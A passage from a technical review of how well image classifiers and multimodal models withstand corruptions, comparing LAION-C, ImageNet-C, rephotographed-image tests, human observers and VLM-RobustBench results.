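| Best person | – | 55.2 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 35.7 |

The two ViT-B models, both medium-sized vision transformers, have almost the same clean accuracy, but the one trained on LAION is 10.7 points worse on LAION-C. Its coarser patches may be the reason. Whatever the cause, training on web images does not guarantee robustness to unfamiliar distortions.

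The models' scores plateau on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories as LAION-C, but still differ widely on LAION-C itself. The easier ImageNet-C version can therefore no longer distinguish the best models. We can't tell from the plateau why they do well, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model that generalises very well would also reach it.

LAION-C is also hard by design. Li and colleagues set the highest level of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B did no better than guessing. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest. Hiding this much of the object would make it hard to classify even if the distortion were familiar to the model, so low accuracy is only weak evidence that the distortion is new to it.

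Li and colleagues also compared the test sets with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network describes every picture by a list of feature values, and the FID compares the averages and the spread of those values between two sets of pictures. For a single feature with averages *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, it would be

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

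For a single feature, the distance between two sets of images is the squared difference between their averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. For example, averages of 2 and 5 with standard deviations of 1 and 3 give a distance of 9 + 4 = 13. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

This supports the claim that LAION-C is less like web pictures overall. But the FID compares whole collections, so it can't show whether LAION contains a few thousand close matches to a particular corruption. The features also came from a CLIP-trained network. If training made those features insensitive to blur, a blurred picture will seem about as close to LAION as a sharp one, whether or not LAION contains many blurred pictures.

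Despite these differences, the two benchmarks mostly rank models the same way. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on the ordinary 1,000-category ImageNet-C, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. If there are no ties, the benchmarks agree on which model is better in about 83% of pairs. Li and colleagues emphasise the disagreements, which are common enough to matter when choosing between two good models. But a higher ImageNet-C score usually goes with better results on distortions that are rare on the web, perhaps partly because both scores rise with clean accuracy.

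### How much could exposure explain?

To check that LAION-C is solvable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions.

| Test pictures | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
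| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted, 16 categories | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The distorted pictures therefore still contain enough information to classify most of them, though the model may rely on cues that people would not use. The gains of 10 to 43 points also show how much training on the test distortions can raise a score. Web training exposes models to these distortions in a much less concentrated way, so it would not necessarily affect ImageNet-C scores as much.

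Models trained on more images seem to be only slightly more robust, which suggests that exposure to web images is not the main source of robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the share of correct answers that became wrong when they altered the images, averaged over six kinds of change, one of which was ImageNet-C. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in this share, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop.

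Larger models usually train on more data, so these two figures overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both factors in one formula, the reduction was only 0.5 points for data and 12.5 points for model size. The most robust model was the largest DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without labels on 142 million selected images. It lost 10.3% of its correct answers, slightly less than the best SigLIP models, which trained on about 155 times as many.

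These results make it unlikely that the number of web pictures alone determines robustness. They are weaker evidence against the idea that exposure to degraded pictures improves it, because the total number of pictures is a poor guide to how many are degraded, and a modest number of blurred examples may already provide most of the benefit.

### Comparison with people

In Li and colleagues' laboratory experiment, 19 people each classified 600 distorted pictures. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons, and earned small bonuses for accuracy. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" in the table is a composite of the best observers for each distortion.

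Early studies found that people were far better than networks at recognising noisy and blurred pictures. On LAION-C, however, the best model averages 67.5%, while a composite of the best human scores averages 55.2%. The models' lead comes from three of the distortions. The highest published score for an individual model on Luminance Checkerboard is 98.6%, compared with 63.4% for the best person. The corresponding scores are 81.0% and 40.4% on Geometric Shapes, and 53.4% and 35.7% on Stickers. People and models are within 3 points of each other on Vertical Lines and Glitched, and the best person leads by about 4 points on Mosaic.

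Models can have higher accuracy on Stickers without being better at recognizing the hidden object. Li and colleagues suggest that when patches cover almost the whole object, models can still use the visible background, such as a strip of open water that makes "boat" a good guess. The models had also learned from more than a million labelled ImageNet pictures, while the people had about ten minutes of practice.

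Li and colleagues then tested whether people and models fail on the same pictures. Their measure, error consistency, is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person is right on 50% of pictures and a model on 70%. With unrelated mistakes, both would be right on 35% and both wrong on 15%, so *p*ₑ is 0.50. If they actually agree on 65%, *κ* is 0.3. Complete agreement would give 1.

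The models' error consistency with people was at most about 0.45. Some models therefore match human accuracy but make their mistakes on noticeably different pictures than people do, so human judgement is a poor guide to which degraded pictures such a model can handle.

### Artificial distortions and real cameras

LAION-C uses corruptions that no camera produces, such as turning pictures into mosaics or covering them with stars. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that web-trained models have probably met every realistic corruption already, so a truly unfamiliar one has to be artificial. This argument justifies using LAION-C to test generalisation, but it does not establish that the scores predict accuracy in fog or through a dirty lens.

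For someone choosing a classifier to use on foggy roads, a model that learned about fog from web images is as useful as one that generalised from clear images. This user needs to know how realistic the benchmark's simulated fog is.

The corruptions in ImageNet-C don't depend on how far objects are from the camera. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo, Atanov and Zamir, 2022) uses the geometry of the scene, so fog can be thicker in front of distant objects and blur can depend on an object's distance from the plane of focus. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper among the work showing that robustness to synthetic corruptions need not carry over uniformly to other changes.

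Wei and colleagues used two existing collections of real photographs, made by rephotographing ImageNet pictures on a screen under 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings, and as prints under 162. They tested 44 classifiers, from AlexNet to recent vision encoders such as DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Most had been trained on captioned web pictures.

The models' average accuracy over 200 categories was 89.5% on the original pictures, 66.9% on the photographed screens and 26.1% on the photographed prints. The print average is low mainly because of extreme settings. In 86 of the 162 settings, the models averaged less than 20%. People may also be unable to recognise some of these photographs, and Wei and colleagues had not yet completed the human check they had planned.

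The milder settings give a fairer comparison with simulated corruptions:

| Change to the picture | Share of correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|
| Nine simulated corruptions, severity 2 | 6.5 |
| Nine simulated corruptions, severity 4 | 13.7 |
| Photographed screens, mild settings | 16.7 |
| Photographed prints, mild settings | 36.0 |

Even "mild" real photographs therefore reduce these models' performance more than fairly strong simulated corruptions do, although the size of each drop depends on which settings count as mild. The simulated results come from one half of the pictures and the photographic results from the other half.

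There is good evidence that simulated corruptions still provide information about web-trained models that clean accuracy does not. Wei and colleagues divided the models into ten groups and predicted each group's accuracy on the milder photographs from the other nine groups. Using clean accuracy alone, the predictions were off by an average of 4.9 points for screens and 6.6 for prints. Adding accuracy and confidence scores from simulated corruptions reduced the average error to 2.7 and 3.0 points.

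Corrupted copies also help to identify which pictures a model will later misclassify. For each correctly classified picture, Wei and colleagues averaged the model's probability for the true category over 18 corrupted copies. The 20% of pictures with the lowest averages contained 67% of the later failures on mild screen photographs and 45% of those on mild prints. Choosing the pictures with the lowest confidence on the uncorrupted version found 58% and 36%. Under the extreme print settings, the corruption average was hardly better than chance.

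Photographs of screens and prints contain real sensor noise and exposure errors, but they show flat surfaces, so they cannot measure how well a model classifies images of fog over a real landscape or of a moving object at close range.

### Current multimodal models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old, so their LAION-C scores are weak evidence about current multimodal models. Such models connect a vision encoder to a language model and can answer questions about a picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 newer ones, all with downloadable weights. They altered pictures in 49 ways, 42 of them at three strengths, for 133 settings.

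The table gives results for six of the models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test that depends strongly on the pictures. Saxena and colleagues report each drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy gained from having the picture. For the largest Qwen model, the picture adds 47.7 points and the average share lost is 3.5%, so the average drop is about 1.7 points. The "altered pictures" column comes from this calculation.

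| Model | Original pictures (%) | No picture (%) | Altered pictures, average (%) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 43.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 42.0 | 87.7 | 30.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 40.0 | 86.3 | 33.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 42.1 | 83.9 | 29.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 41.2 | 82.5 | 32.1 |

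Accuracy drops little on average, but a few alterations lower it sharply. The worst are a resizing operation, which the benchmark calls "upsample", and elastic warping. The strength of an alteration also does not reliably predict its effect. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded alterations caused at full strength.

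This pattern fits the exposure argument, since dark and compressed pictures are common on the web and upside-down or warped ones are presumably rarer. Saxena and colleagues suggest instead that the pattern arises because most vision encoders cut the picture into patches, and warping and resizing disturb the structure within each patch. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

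Question answering can also hide visual damage, because a language model can sometimes guess the answer from the text. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test where seeing the pictures raises accuracy by only about 12 points, the smallest Qwen model did slightly better with altered pictures than with the originals. These accuracies therefore aren't comparable with those of image classifiers. The benchmark's mCE isn't comparable either, because on MMBench it divides by Gemma-3-12B's errors instead of AlexNet's.

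Smaller experiments also found modest losses. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) blurred 100 pictures for which two models had both answered correctly. A compressed Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and SmolVLM2 with 500 million each lost 3 points, but the test used too few pictures to detect a small difference between them.

In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a multimodal model's accuracy on questions about pictures was 59.3% under the mildest blur and 55.3% under the strongest. For noise, compression and underexposure, accuracy differed by 1 point or less between the mildest and strongest settings. With overexposure, accuracy was nearly 4 points higher at the strongest setting than at the mildest, so differences of a few points in this experiment may be due to chance.

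### Ensembles and blur layers in web-trained models

The large comparisons by Li and colleagues, Wei and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues tested existing models one at a time, without averaging their predictions or adding blur layers. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) does combine several vision encoders in LLaVA, an open multimodal model, but it tests the ensemble on deliberate attacks. In a separate test on common corruptions, two of the encoders held up better than other encoders built for robustness. The corruption result is evidence about the choice of encoder, and resistance to attacks is a poor predictor of how the ensemble would do on noise or fog.

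Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which lack the strided skip connections where blurring helped ResNets most. Convolutional encoders trained on web images, such as the ConvNeXts in Li and colleagues' comparison, would be more suitable for testing blur layers.

The LAION-C scores suggest that ensembling could help or hurt accuracy. A large BEiT v2 model, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, correctly classifies 43.8% of pictures with Stickers but only 11.8% with Geometric Shapes. A CLIP-trained ViT-L of similar size scores 22.4% and 55.4% on the same two sets. Ensembles benefit when their models make different mistakes, as these two clearly do. But on Geometric Shapes the BEiT model does little better than guessing, and if it is confident in its wrong answers, averaging the two models' predictions could be less accurate than using the ViT-L alone.
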